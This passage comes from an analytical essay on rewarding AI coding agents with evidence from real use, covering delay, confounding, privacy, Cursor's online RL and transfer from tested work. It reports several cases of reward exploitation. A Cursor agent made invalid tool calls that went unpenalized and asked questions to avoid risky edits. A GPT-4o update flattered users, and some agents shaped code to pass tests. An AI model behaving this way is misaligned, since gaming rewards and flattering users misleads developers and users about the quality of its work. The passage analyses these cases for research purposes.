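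The judge trained on real use also helped choose among attempts. On SWE-bench problems where the choice among eight attempts mattered, picking the one rated highest by the judge raised the success rate by 15.9 points over a random pick, though tests decided what counted as success. Wang and colleagues present the judge as a possible reward for reinforcement learning, but their experiments use it to choose among attempts, stop hopeless ones early and select examples for the agent to imitate. It is still an open question whether using it as a reward would produce software that people keep for longer.

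### Why use is hard to turn into a reward

Delay is the most obvious obstacle. The charity's volunteers open the application once a month, and the second currency may arrive in two years. By then the policy will have changed many times. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same request, but a customer normally receives one application and produces one outcome. A developer can compare outcomes across many customers instead, but the charity alone has too few people. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of volunteers who manage without help would take about 350 volunteers per version.

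Outcomes also have causes other than quality. Volunteers will keep using a bad expense form if it is the only way to get their money back. A maintainer may leave a good change unmerged because another one fixed the bug first, as Alam and colleagues found. Bad code can survive because developers are afraid to change it. Randomly giving different customers different versions would remove much of this confounding, but it would mean knowingly giving some of them the worse version.

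Training on records of use also raises privacy concerns. A record of somebody using the expense application may contain names, bank details and clinic visits, and a coding agent's conversations contain its customers' code. The developer needs permission to train on this material and has to keep the model from reproducing it. Li and colleagues rebuilt confidential business cases with invented people and records, keeping the relations between the records. This preserves the structure of a task but not a real customer's reaction to the result.

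Some developers do train on reactions directly. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, describes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

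$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make only suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance. According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This works because the reaction comes within seconds and one programmer's choice concerns one small edit. Acceptance was also both the reward and the measure of success, so these figures can't show whether the accepted code was better.

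Longer tasks gave the agent more ways to exploit the reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) reports that Cursor's coding agent learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded attempts with such calls and so never penalized them. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

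A reward from users can also favour whatever pleases them at the moment. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding the behaviour in check. Volunteers might similarly give top marks to an expense application that approves every claim at once, and the treasurer would discover the invalid claims only at the end of the year.

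Evidence from use therefore seems better for checking judges than for replacing them. A developer could compare a judge's scores for released applications with what happened to those applications six months later, and retrain or discard the judge if the two were barely correlated.

### Whether skill on tested tasks carries over

If tests remain the main source of reward, it matters a lot whether an agent that gets better at tested work also gets better at untested work. There is reason to expect some improvement, because building a user-friendly form requires reading a request closely, finding the relevant code and noticing when something is broken, and tests train all of these abilities. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) concludes from its training experiments that the quality, diversity and realism of training environments are key to skills that generalize. Reflection's model also improved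 at web searches that were not in its training.

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues provides a more controlled comparison. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples each and varied only the examples and their rewards:

| Training | Average on maths | Average on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Maths, rewarded for correct answers | 51.9 | 22.6 |
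| Open-ended requests, rewarded with RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

Training on maths alone produced 13.0 of the 21.5 points that direct training produced on open-ended requests, or about 60%. That transfer could be called considerable, although the researchers describe it as poor. Random rewards on open-ended requests had raised the score only to 11.0, so not just any training would have produced this gain. But the starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions, and some of the 13 points may reflect little more than learning to give a complete answer, which an agent that writes working applications can already do. The last row is perhaps the most useful for a developer, since mixing in open-ended examples did not lower the maths score and brought the open-ended score close to the best.

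The argument against transfer is that tests can reward choices that hurt an untested quality. Some agents in *Building to the Test* put everything in one file, which may pass the tests sooner than building a proper library. Shared skills would then improve the untested quality while the reward worsened it. The net effect could differ between qualities, so training might make error messages clearer but the code harder to extend.

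*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) appears to show such a split. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

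This fits the idea that training on checkable work improves engineering more than it improves judgment about open-ended questions. However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of test-based training, because it had no copy of either model without it. Nobody can tell whether that training improved research judgment, worsened it or left it unchanged. Both models also learned from other material and other rewards, and outsiders can't separate those effects. Research may also be harder than engineering regardless of the reward, and two papers are a small sample.

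An experiment could isolate the effect by training only one of two copies of a model on tested software tasks, then having both build applications such as the charity's. Volunteers who didn't know which copy had built which application would try to enter a bus fare, and developers would try to add a currency. There seem to be no controlled results of this kind for software. The nearest ones, such as the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, use text tasks and rely partly on language models to measure untested qualities.
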